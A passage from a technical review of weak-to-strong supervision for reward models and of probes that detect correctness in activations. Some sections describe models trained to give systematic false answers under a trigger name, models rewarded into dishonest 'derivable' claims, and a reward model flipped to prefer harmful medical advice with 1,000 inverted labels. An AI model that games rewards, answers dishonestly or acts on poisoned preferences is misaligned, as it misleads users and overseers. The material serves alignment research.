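This third result matters for anyone who reads PGR as a measure of prior knowledge. In a hypothetical example, a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the experimenter flips 20% of its labels, which leaves 62% of the labels correct (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A student that averages out the flips gets back to 70%. With a ceiling of 80%, its PGR is 8/18, or 0.44, even though it has corrected none of the supervisor's own errors. Real supervisors probably make both kinds of mistake, since a small model's judgments in close cases can depend on chance details of its training.

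An experimenter could separate pretrained knowledge from label fitting by training the weak supervisor several times with different random seeds. Errors that appear in only one run are close to noise, and a student could average them out. Errors that all the runs share are systematic, so a student that gets those items right is probably using something other than the labels.

Burns and colleagues also compared types of label error on many of their language datasets. They flipped the same number of correct labels each time, choosing random items, the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the items on which the ceiling model was least confident, or those on which it was most confidently correct. They compared the resulting labels with those of a real weak supervisor with the same accuracy.

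The students' accuracy often improved throughout training when labels were flipped at random, but when the errors came from a real supervisor, it often improved and then fell as the students learned the errors. Accuracy fell much sooner when the longest prompts had the wrong labels, because "reverse the verdict if the prompt is long" is an easy rule to learn. A reward model may learn raters' preference for long answers just as easily.

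The Internal Coherence Maximization experiments seem to contradict this, since random errors did more harm than the model's own errors, perhaps because a prompt holds too few labelled examples for random errors to average out well.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to the end of every prompt that presented the supervisor's label as someone's opinion and asked what the model thought. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, though some tasks still showed a gain. Neither the student's knowledge nor the accuracy of the labels had changed. A student that knows better than its supervisor can therefore still have a PGR near zero if the supervisor's errors are easy to predict.

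### Gain and misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a theorem that accounts for the first two SciQ results. Their student has a frozen representation and learns a function on top of it, such as a linear head, by minimising the squared difference from the supervisor's scores. If the true scores are among those the student could learn to give, then

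student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Both errors are average squared differences from the true scores. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's scores and the supervisor's.

In the geometric proof, each complete set of scores is a point in space. The points the student can produce form a convex region that contains the true scores. Training takes the student to the point in this region nearest to the supervisor's scores. At that point, the angle between the directions to the supervisor's scores and to the true scores is at least 90 degrees. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance between the supervisor's scores and the true scores is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student's scores to each.

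Suppose two answers have true scores of 2 and 0, and the student's features let it change the first score but hold the second at 0. The supervisor gives both answers a score of 1, so the student's best fit to those labels is 1 and 0. The supervisor's squared errors total 2, the student's total 1, and the misfit between the student's scores and the supervisor's is 1. The student reproduces the supervisor's error on the first answer because its features can express that error, but they cannot express the error on the second.

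A SciQ student that can reproduce its supervisor exactly has no misfit, so the theorem guarantees it no gain. Random label flips are almost all misfit, so the gain is large. Under the theorem, the gain depends on whether the student's features can express the supervisor's errors, regardless of whether those errors are noise or misconceptions. Pretraining contributes by shaping those features.

The result is attractive in practice because an experimenter can measure misfit without correct labels. But a student with useless features would also fit its supervisor badly, so misfit predicts a gain only if the student can at least approximately represent the truth. Charikar and colleagues extend the theorem to approximate cases and finite samples by adding error terms. The extended theorem still requires a convex set of functions and squared error, so it applies better to a linear head than to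 a fully trained reward model with a Bradley-Terry loss.

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) let the strong model's features change during training. They analyse reward learning in two-layer networks, where the true reward is a sum over several tasks and each task depends on one direction in the input. For each task, the strong model starts with a small subspace that contains the right direction, but not with the direction itself. A weak model that specialises in one task then scores inputs that the strong model generates, most of which lie in that task's subspace.

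The strong model provably finds the direction after a number of samples that grows roughly as s^(3/2), where *s* is the dimension of the subspace. The full input dimension hardly matters, because pretraining has already narrowed the search to the subspace. In the simulation, the inputs have 1,024 dimensions and the subspace has 128. Under further conditions, the model also keeps its features for the other tasks.

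The proof assumes the pretrained subspaces, so it explains how a weak supervisor could select from existing knowledge but is not evidence that real models have such knowledge. It also does not show that the student outperforms its supervisor on the target task, because it guarantees only that the student's error is about as low as the supervisor's. The student's only advantage is that it retains other abilities the supervisor never had.

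Awano and Suzuki also suggest that generative fine-tuning, which is extra training on relevant text, may concentrate the model's inputs on the right subspace. But it could also pull features for other tasks towards that subspace.

### Testing the student on other people's preferences

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained weakly supervised reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others, where patterns specific to the first might not help. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The supervisor learned from half of each training set, with its original labels, then relabelled the other half for the student with probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels.

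Llama 3.2 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B supervised Qwen3 8B. All four models were instruction-tuned. The table shows some results for students trained on the weak labels with no special method. The last column gives the student's lead over its supervisor, in percentage points, on the two other datasets in the same category.

| Family | Training data | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Lead elsewhere |
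|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | 74.03 | 75.74 | 79.34 | 32% | 1.5 and 4.8 |
| Llama | Anthropic Helpful | 69.47 | 72.60 | 72.64 | 99% | 4.6 and 5.0 |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | 74.94 | 76.68 | 77.31 | 73% | 5.8 and 0.6 |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | 75.74 | 72.68 | 79.23 | −88% | 0.0 and 0.2 |
| Qwen | Anthropic Helpful | 71.05 | 71.50 | 71.31 | 173% | 5.6 and 5.2 |
| Qwen | PKU-SafeRLHF | 87.97 | 88.79 | 88.05 | about 1,000% | 1.4 and 1.9 |

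The PGR in the last row is 1,537% because its denominator, the gap between supervisor and ceiling, is only 0.08 points. That gap is one pair out of the 1,222 in the PKU-SafeRLHF test, and sampling error on a test of this size is about 0.9 points. With the confidence term, the student scored 89.20%, which is 1.23 points, or about 15 pairs, above its supervisor. If the ceiling model had ranked two fewer pairs correctly, the same student would have had a PGR of about −1,500%. When correct labels barely help the larger model, the raw difference between student and supervisor is the better measure.

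Weak supervision looks somewhat better in Le and colleagues' accuracy figures than in their text, which stresses that success on the training dataset often fails to transfer. Over all 12 combinations of family and training dataset, the student beat its supervisor by an average of 1.2 points on its training dataset and 2.4 points on the others. Students were, on average, 6.4 points behind a model trained on correct labels from the test dataset, but models trained on correct labels from the student's training dataset were already 5.2 points behind. So only 1.2 points of the shortfall came from the supervisor's errors, and the rest came from moving between datasets.

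If the student drew on its base model, its lead should be larger on unfamiliar data, since the supervisor never labelled any of those pairs. But some habits also carry over between datasets. Raters or AI judges chose the longer answer 56–59% of the time in the three helpfulness datasets, but only 34–43% of the time in the three harmlessness datasets. A student that learned only a length preference would therefore beat chance on every dataset in its category.

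To keep the student close to its base model, Le and colleagues added a penalty that they call representation anchoring. A frozen copy of the student processes the same answers, and the loss grows with the squared distance between the two models' final-layer activations:

loss = preference loss + λ × average squared change in the activations

Anchoring protects a reward model's features more directly than the earlier method of Yang and colleagues, which made the model keep its ability to generate text. For Llama trained on HelpSteer3, anchoring raised accuracy from 75.7% to 77.6% on HelpSteer3 and from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful. Across all the transfers, it reduced the shortfall due to the supervisor's errors from 1.2 points to 0.2.

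Stopping early, using a smaller adapter and penalising changes to the weights also helped in the Llama test on HelpSteer3, but none did as well overall as anchoring. The weight penalty did better than anchoring on UltraFeedback and worse on Anthropic Helpful. All of these methods limit how much training on the labels can change the model, so their success suggests that ordinary training was discarding something useful. But the limit must be loose. The best anchoring strength was the weakest of the three that Le and colleagues tried, so an even weaker one might do better.

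Anchoring also failed in some cases. When Qwen was trained on HelpSteer3, the anchored student scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, while its supervisor and the unanchored student both scored 59.4%. Changing the anchor's strength or layer did not fix this. A Qwen model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels scored only 58.4% on the same test, so the supervisor's mistakes can't be the main problem. The two datasets are very different, with preferred answers averaging 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful.

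### Labels that are wrong by design

A weak supervisor is still right most of the time, but Puri and Prakash (2026) tested what happens when every label is wrong in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. Inverting all the labels is uninformative when the head starts from random weights, so they began with two finished reward models, built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and already trained on 26 million preference pairs. They trained each model for a single pass on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which the harmful answer was labeled as chosen. One chosen answer told the parents of a two-year-old who had just had a first seizure that an emergency visit was usually unnecessary.

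The test had 799 pairs of answers from eight areas of advice, written by a different language model from the one that wrote the training pairs. Before the extra training, the Llama-based model preferred the sound answer in every pair. After training on medical pairs, it preferred the harmful answer in 88% of the test pairs, including 97% of those on legal advice, 83% on finance and 55% on relationships. After training on financial pairs, it preferred the harmful answer in 98% of the test pairs.

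The thousand medical labels plainly overrode the model's earlier preferences, but they can't have taught it which legal advice is harmful. To get the legal pairs wrong so consistently, the model must already have represented the difference between harmful and harmless legal advice, and the labels reversed which one it preferred. An accuracy of 3% is therefore as much evidence of knowledge as one of 97%, which is easy to miss when a benchmark reports only accuracy.

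The knowledge could come from the 26 million earlier labels instead of pretraining, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. A surface cue could also contribute, since the harmful answers tended to have a more reassuring tone. Puri and Prakash matched the answers for length and hedging, and wrote the sound answers in a separate pass so that they would not read as deliberate contrasts to the harmful ones. They also trained a control model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was labeled as chosen. It preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of test pairs, so a general preference for warmth explains at most a small part of the effect.

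Before training, the sound answers led the harmful ones by an average of 37 points. After training on the control set of 1,000 harmless pairs about politeness, they led by only 3. With the inverted labels, the harmful answers led by 2.6 points after medical training and 3.6 after financial training. Most of the change was therefore a side effect of training on a narrow dataset, and only a small further shift depended on which answers the labels favoured. The wide initial lead did little to protect the original preference. After 10 of the 63 training steps on inverted labels, the Llama-based model's lead for sound answers had shrunk to 8 or 9 points, although it still got over 90% of pairs right.

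The reversal was narrower than a general preference for harm. On RewardBench 2, the two retrained Llama-based models lost about 5 points overall, and their safety scores fell only from 96.3 to 89.8 and 85.3. On open-ended questions, such as what someone would wish for, they preferred harmful answers in 17% and 37% of pairs. Nearly all the settings had a single training run, and both reward models came from the same developer.

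Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same pairs, using DPO. Llama's preference for harmful answers rose from 25% to about 70%, and Qwen's from 23% to about 30%. They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than the language models. However, they used a different measure for the language models, ranking answers by average probability per token, which depends on wording as well as on the model's preference.

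### Leaked answers and human errors

Burns and colleagues name pretraining leakage as one reason their results may be too optimistic. Their models were trained on a great deal of human text, probably including questions much like those in the tests, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to elicit.

Leakage is less of a problem for separating pretrained knowledge from label fitting than for predicting how people could supervise future AI systems. An answer that the base model learned from a forum during pretraining is still pretrained knowledge. Leakage does blur the distinction if the text contained judgments like those under test, such as people explaining which of two answers is better, because pretraining has then already supplied something like labels.

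They replied with an experiment on DINO image models, which learn from images alone, without labels. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled 40,000 ImageNet photographs. The students, linear probes on the frozen DINO models, learned from those labels and were tested on another 10,000 photographs.

| Student's frozen model | AlexNet | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
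| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

A student can therefore outperform its supervisor even when its pretraining used no labels. The DINO models had already learned which images resemble each other, and AlexNet's labels were accurate enough to name the groups. However, the experiment had no control with random label errors, so some of the gain may come from averaging out errors in the labels. It is also unclear whether the result carries over to preferences between texts, because visual similarity is a much better guide to what a photograph shows than similarity between answers is to which answer is better.

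The other concern is that future models may imitate human errors easily. The students in these experiments had no special practice at predicting a small language model's errors, whereas a model trained on human text has had a lot of practice at predicting what people believe, including their misconceptions. The finding that larger students copy fewer errors might then reverse, because a larger model would also be better at predicting what its raters believe. The near-zero PGR when the prompt included the supervisor's verdict gives an idea of the worst case. The inverted advice labels also support this concern, since a reward model learned to repeat an error within 63 steps when the error followed a distinction it already represented.

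Experiments with small models as supervisors can't settle this question. Burns and colleagues suggest having third graders supervise the strongest models. For reward models, an experimenter could recruit raters who share a known misconception, train a reward model on their comparisons, and test it on pairs where the misconception leads to the wrong choice. A second reward model, trained on labels from a small model that is as accurate as the raters, would be the control.

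Some researchers instead try to remove bad labels before training. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali et al., 2026) trains process reward models for biology on weak labels from several sources. Some labels come from language models that judge each step with different background information. Others come from models that try to finish the solution from that step, and the step counts as correct if enough attempts reach the known answer. *DC-W2S* then sorts the labels by how much the sources agree on a step and how much they agree on similar steps.

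Comparing labels from several sources can catch scattered errors, but it misses errors that all the sources share. For instance, if a wrong step is easy to recover from, most attempts to finish the solution will succeed, and a language model with access to the final answer may also mark the step correct. Human raters who share a misconception will likewise agree on the wrong label.

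## Probing for a correctness direction

A reward model that repeats its raters' mistakes may still have activations that separate correct answers from incorrect ones. An experimenter can check this with a probe, a small classifier that takes the frozen model's activations as input. The probe is trained on labels for whether each answer is true, regardless of which answer the raters preferred. Comparing a probe fitted to the base model with one fitted to the finished reward model can show how training on preference labels changed this separation.

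### Fitting a probe to truth

The experimenter needs questions with some answers that are right and some that are wrong. The model processes each question and answer, and the probe turns the last token's activations *h* into a probability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u · h + b))

Logistic regression finds the direction *u* and the constant *b*. A linear reward head on a frozen base model has almost the same form, so the main difference is in the labels. The probe's labels mark whether an answer is correct, so the Mercury answer would be labeled "wrong" even if every rater chose it. The probe also classifies one answer at a time, which is why it needs *b*. A reward head only ranks answers, so it can give a high score to the better of two wrong ones.

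The probe must be tested on questions it wasn't trained on, so all the answers to a question have to be on the same side of the train-test split. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

A probe can be even simpler than logistic regression. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, probed 11 language models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They first used the labels to find between two and eight informative dimensions, depending on the model. Within those dimensions, it was enough to average the activations of the correct and wrong answers separately, then check which average a new answer was closer to. With GPT-2, 25 labelled answers gave an AUROC of 0.69, about 90% of what the full data gave. Twenty-five labels can hardly contain the facts needed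 for hundreds of other questions, so whatever the probe picked up was already in the activations.

### Comparing probes with the model's own answers

The most striking results come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Cho and colleagues compared their probes with two methods that use only a model's output. One prompts the model to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The other, semantic entropy, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. The table gives AUROCs and includes contrast-consistent search, the label-free probe that served as a baseline for Internal Coherence Maximization. The GPT-2 models are only pretrained, and the other two models are instruction-tuned.

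| Model | Asking the model | Semantic entropy | Contrast-consistent search | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The gap is much smaller on ordinary questions. On three other datasets, asking Qwen2 7B gave scores of 0.93 to 0.95, and measuring the distance to the two averages gave 0.91 to 0.97. Cho and colleagues explain that on TruthfulQA the model confidently gives the misconception as its answer, so its output does not indicate whether the answer is correct.

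The GPT-2 result suggests another explanation for part of the gap. A model with 124 million parameters seems unlikely to encode the truth about so many popular misconceptions. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are mostly things people commonly say, so a probe trained on labels could learn what misconceptions sound like without any knowledge of the facts.

Training on labels also gives the probe an advantage unrelated to hidden knowledge. In *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), probes on two older language models outperformed direct questions to the same models on all three datasets, by less than 1 point to more than 20. Most disagreements occurred where the probe or the model had low confidence, and much of the probe's lead came from better calibration. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on true answers. Questioning the fine-tuned model outperformed probing the original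 by 6.9 and 4.0 points on two datasets and did 1.7 points worse on the third. A probe's lead over a model that was not fine-tuned is therefore weak evidence that the model has knowledge missing from its answers.

### Contrast-consistent search and its critics

Contrast-consistent search tries to find truth without any truth labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, began from the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question. The method runs each question through the model twice, once with each answer attached. It subtracts the average "yes" activations from every "yes" version and the average "no" activations from every "no" version, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then looks for a direction that minimises

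loss = [p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

where p(yes) is the probability the probe gives to the "yes" version being true. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. On its own it would accept 0.5 for everything, so the second term rewards confidence. If the probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25.

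Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns, Ye and colleagues used whichever reading scored better on the test set, so the result depends on a little label information. They also tested the method with wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the method's accuracy.

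A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) objected in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter *q*. The probe gives 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, and a probe that tracks truth cannot score lower. The proof shows only that such a probe exists. The probe may not be linear, and training may not find it.

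In their experiments, training often found such a feature. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many of the probes instead separated the two words perfectly. In another version, the prompt mentioned what someone called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted her opinion.

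The Alice experiment matters most for reward models. A correctness probe is meant to separate truth from rater preference, but contrast-consistent search can't do this because both are equally consistent. If raters prefer one of two answers, they don't prefer the other. Truth labels help, provided that raters would reject some of the true answers.

### Controls for a correctness probe

Even with truth labels, a probe may succeed by learning something from its training data that the model doesn't represent. Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They worked with parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In the control task, each word gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The model's activations can't contain these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. They then define

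selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

At similar accuracy, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks, which is one reason to keep a correctness probe linear.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language, since the best model for it only memorises. Correctness is also harder to control for because answers seldom recur. If every answer gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on new answers, so the control is uninformative. The experimenter has to assign the random labels to something that does recur, such as topics. For example, a coin toss could decide whether all answers about planets are labelled correct. A probe that does well on this control has only recognised topics.

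*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predict success from a language model's activations at different positions in the text. Some positions have higher success rates, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One control gives each position a random label. A second shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves the position's success rate but breaks the link to particular questions. The real probes' AUROC was higher than this second control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent for a correctness probe would be to shuffle the truth labels within each topic.

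A probe can have high selectivity without detecting correctness. If correct answers tend to be longer, a probe that detects only length will do well with the real labels and badly with random ones, so its selectivity will be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, which is too strong a claim for correctness.

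A length baseline can catch this, as it can with a frozen head. Cho and colleagues found that a probe using only answer length reached an AUROC of 0.54, and that balancing the lengths of right and wrong answers lowered the main probe's score by just 1.3%. On answers worded in ways it had not seen, the probe scored 0.926. They take this to rule out that the probe detects how plausible an answer sounds, but a reworded misconception may sound just as plausible. Matching right and wrong answers on the probability the base model assigns them would be a better control. A second probe given only the answers would also help, since it can't use the question each one was meant to address.

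A probe for truth should also work on new topics. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone, its average AUROC on three other datasets was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On a fourth, HaluEval, it was 0.18 to 0.47, so the probe tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, with a direction nearly perpendicular to the TruthfulQA one. A different feature of the activations therefore separated right from wrong answers in each dataset.

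Training on several datasets at once raised the average on an unseen dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models, but it stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 for the GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models are both smaller and pretrained only, so the comparison can't show whether size or instruction tuning explains the gap. If instruction tuning does, a correctness direction that works across topics may come partly from the labels used in that tuning.

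### From the base model to the reward model

With a probe that passes these controls, the experimenter can follow the correctness direction through reward-model training:

1. Fit the probe on the base model's activations and test it on new questions.
2. Train the reward model, then apply the same probe to its activations without changing it.
3. Fit a fresh probe on the reward model's activations.
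4. Compare the accuracy and the directions of the two probes.
5. Remove the correctness direction while the reward model runs, and see whether its scores change.

The accuracies from the first three steps can come out in several ways.

| Probe on base model | Same probe on reward model | Fresh probe on reward model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | The distinction survived in place |
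| Accurate | Near chance | Accurate | Training moved it to another direction |
| Accurate | Near chance | Near chance | Training destroyed it or made it nonlinear |
| Near chance | Near chance | Accurate | Training supplied it or made it linear |

The last row is the hardest to interpret, as OpenAI's 2023 experiments on weak supervision show. On a set of language tasks, probes fitted with true labels on the pretrained model averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on a weak supervisor's labels and then fitted a probe with true labels, the probe reached 78%. Training on partly wrong labels had made the true distinction easier for a probe to detect. The weak labels may have supplied some of the missing information, since most of them were right, but much of the gain probably came from rearranging what the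 model already had. The 10-point gap between probing and full fine-tuning therefore probably overstates what the true labels taught.

Two probes can have perpendicular directions and still give every answer the same score. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a model that stores the same fact in two separate activations, where one probe might use only the first and another only the second. The experimenter should therefore compare the probes' scores as well as the angle between their directions. Fitting two probes to separate halves of the data on the same model would show how much the scores and the angle vary by chance.

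Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) carried out the third step on finished reward models in *Probing Preference Representations*. They froze public reward models and trained classifiers on the models' final activations for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On the easier, two-class version of the correctness task, GPM, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 72.6%, compared with 69.4% for a baseline built on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They conclude that reward models capture human preferences in their representations.

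This comparison gives little evidence about the source of a judgment, because the baselines had also been through preference training and so no score shows what the base model encoded before it. The correctness labels are human ratings of answers, which may share the raters' errors. The scores also look odd. The two highest correctness scores were both exactly 74.5%, from reward models with 7 and 2 billion parameters built on different base models, and five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. Scores would repeat like this if some classifiers gave nearly every answer the most common label. If so, a classifier would get 74.5% by ignoring the activations, and the models with lower scores may encode more about correctness.

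### Probes after training on errors

The main evidence on whether a correctness probe transfers from truthful to untruthful behaviour comes from question-answering language models. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models to make systematic mistakes only when the prompt contained the name "Bob", and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". In the addition task, for example, the models learned to accept a sum in "Bob" prompts if it equalled the true total with its first digit increased by one.

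"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. The model's answer matches the truth for Alice but differs from it for Bob, so the test shows which of the two a probe tracks. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. When the probes were trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79. The corresponding AUROCs were 0.53 for a probe that followed Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts.

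Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed Bob. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance on the type of question used in training. A reward model's head takes its input from the last layer, where wrong labels are likely to have the strongest effect, so a probe on that layer alone could miss knowledge that earlier layers still contain.

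Even at the last layer, a fresh probe trained with true labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862, close to the 0.867 of one trained on Alice's. The activations on Bob's prompts therefore still encoded correctness, even though it could not be decoded with the transferred probe. This result corresponds to the second row of the table above.

Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels for fitting, recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on both characters' questions. This is roughly what Farquhar and colleagues would expect, since mixing the two characters gives the search other consistent features to find.

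Quirky models are an easier test for probing than a reward model trained only on biased raters, because the fine-tuning that taught them Bob's errors also gave them correct labels for Alice. Those labels may have kept the correct answers readable from the model's activations, or even taught the model some of them. The closest equivalent would be a reward model trained on two groups of raters, each identified by a tag in the prompt, where only one group makes a systematic mistake. Training another reward model on the mistaken group alone would show whether a probe can still recover the correct answers without the other group's labels.

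*Honesty Is a Race* comes closer to that harder case. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, in which the model must decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The answer "derivable" earned reward even without a valid proof. In ten runs from one starting model, the trained models gave the honest answer on at most 20% of the puzzles where the statement did not follow.

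The researchers fitted the probe to the model before reinforcement learning and reused it unchanged afterward. It still ranked derivable statements above underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But at its original cutoff, it now classified 55–98% of the underivable statements as derivable. Training had moved the underivable statements along the probe's direction without merging them with the derivable ones. Fitting a new probe would have reset the cutoff and hidden this shift. An unchanged probe also can't depend on a distinction that arose only during reinforcement learning.

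The starting model had already been fine-tuned on the same kind of puzzle, so a correctness direction found before reinforcement learning did not necessarily come from pretraining. A fixed probe may also stop working after training. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 study by Nabi in which the same kind of training preserved the accuracy of newly trained probes but rotated their direction. The probe's cutoff matters less for a reward model, which compares two answers to one prompt, so the test is whether the unchanged probe still scores the correct answer higher.

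### Removing the direction

A probe can identify correct answers perfectly from a reward model's activations even if the model scores answers only by length. Testing whether the model relies on correctness therefore requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the score.

At the last layer this takes only algebra. Let *P* be the projection onto the directions to remove, so that h − Ph is what remains of the activations. Then

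w · (h − Ph) = (w − Pw) · h

Removing directions from the activations has the same effect as removing them from the head. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) edited the heads of eight public reward models this way, though the directions they used represent reward hacking, not correctness. They built pairs of a good answer and a similar one with a single flaw, such as a missing caveat. For each type of flaw that a reward model handled badly, they averaged the activation differences over the training pairs where the model preferred the flawed answer. They then subtracted α times the head's component along these averages. On the targeted flaws, the share of pairs in which the good answer scored higher rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points. The backbone did not change, so the rankings of those pairs depended on the edited directions.

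The method needs two changes to test reliance on correctness. Each direction *v* is built from pairs in which the flawed answer scored higher, so w · v must be positive. Removing the direction completely (α = 1) brings w · v to zero, but Liu, Bo and colleagues chose values of α between 1.1 and 2.5 for all eight reward models, which makes it negative. The edited head therefore penalises what it used to reward, and the gain of 21.1 points combines removal with a mild reversal. A test of reliance should set α to exactly 1. It should also take the correctness direction from truth labels on a separate set of questions, without selecting pairs by the reward model's scores.

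Removing a single direction is often not enough. In Jiang's example of the fact stored twice, deleting one copy leaves the other. If the model uses the deleted copy, its performance collapses even though the information is still available. If it uses the other copy, its performance doesn't change even though it relies completely on the information. Jiang found the same problem in small models trained on tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets. After the probe's direction was removed, a new probe matched the original probe's accuracy in every case tested.

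The remedy is to fit a probe, remove its direction, fit another, and continue until no linear probe beats chance. In one pretrained model, removing a single direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, while removing the whole set eliminated nearly all of it. The first result alone might have been taken as proof that the model did not use that direction. Removing many directions can lower accuracy whatever they encode, so Jiang also removed random sets of the same size. In two pretrained models, removing the random sets lowered accuracy by under 3%, compared with 71% and 89% for the probe directions. Probes worked best several layers after the layer where removal lowered accuracy most.

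Adding a direction instead of deleting it has given mixed results. Cho and colleagues added their TruthfulQA direction to the activations of Qwen2 7B while it answered questions. The error rate was 61% with the strongest push away from correctness and 52% with the strongest push towards it, while random directions changed it by less than one point. Erasing the direction reduced detection to chance. This shows only that a probe needs the direction, although they treat it as evidence of necessity, because they measured the probe's accuracy and not the model's answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of deriving a direction for a model's success, most of them from a correctness probe or the same activations. None consistently improved the model's answers to new questions, though the tests were small.

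Some probe directions may be better candidates than others. Mallen and colleagues found that the direction given by the difference between the average activations on true and false statements affected the quirky models' outputs far more than the direction found by logistic regression.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found larger effects in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They trained a probe to predict whether a language model would solve a problem, then zeroed the 1% of activations in one layer that the probe weighted most. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over four layers, while recall of facts was largely unaffected. Zeroing random activations barely changed accuracy. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen activations may just be unusually large ones. The experiment also measures problem-solving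 ability, which a reward model could lose while still recognising correct answers.

To test a reward model by removal, the experimenter would delete the full set of correctness directions at several layers and at every token, because later layers can otherwise copy the information back from earlier tokens. The experimenter would then measure the score difference between right and wrong answers, especially in conflict cases. If the model favoured the correct answer in those cases before the deletion but performs at chance afterwards, and deleting random sets of directions does not affect it, then it was relying on the information the probes found.

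Removing everything that predicts correctness also removes whatever is correlated with correctness in the probe's training data. If correct answers there were usually longer, the deleted directions would include length, and the scores of a reward model that relied only on length would change too. The probe's data therefore need right and wrong answers with the same distribution of lengths and styles. Jiang's method removes only what a linear probe can detect, so a reward model whose scores don't change may still be using information about correctness that is encoded nonlinearly.
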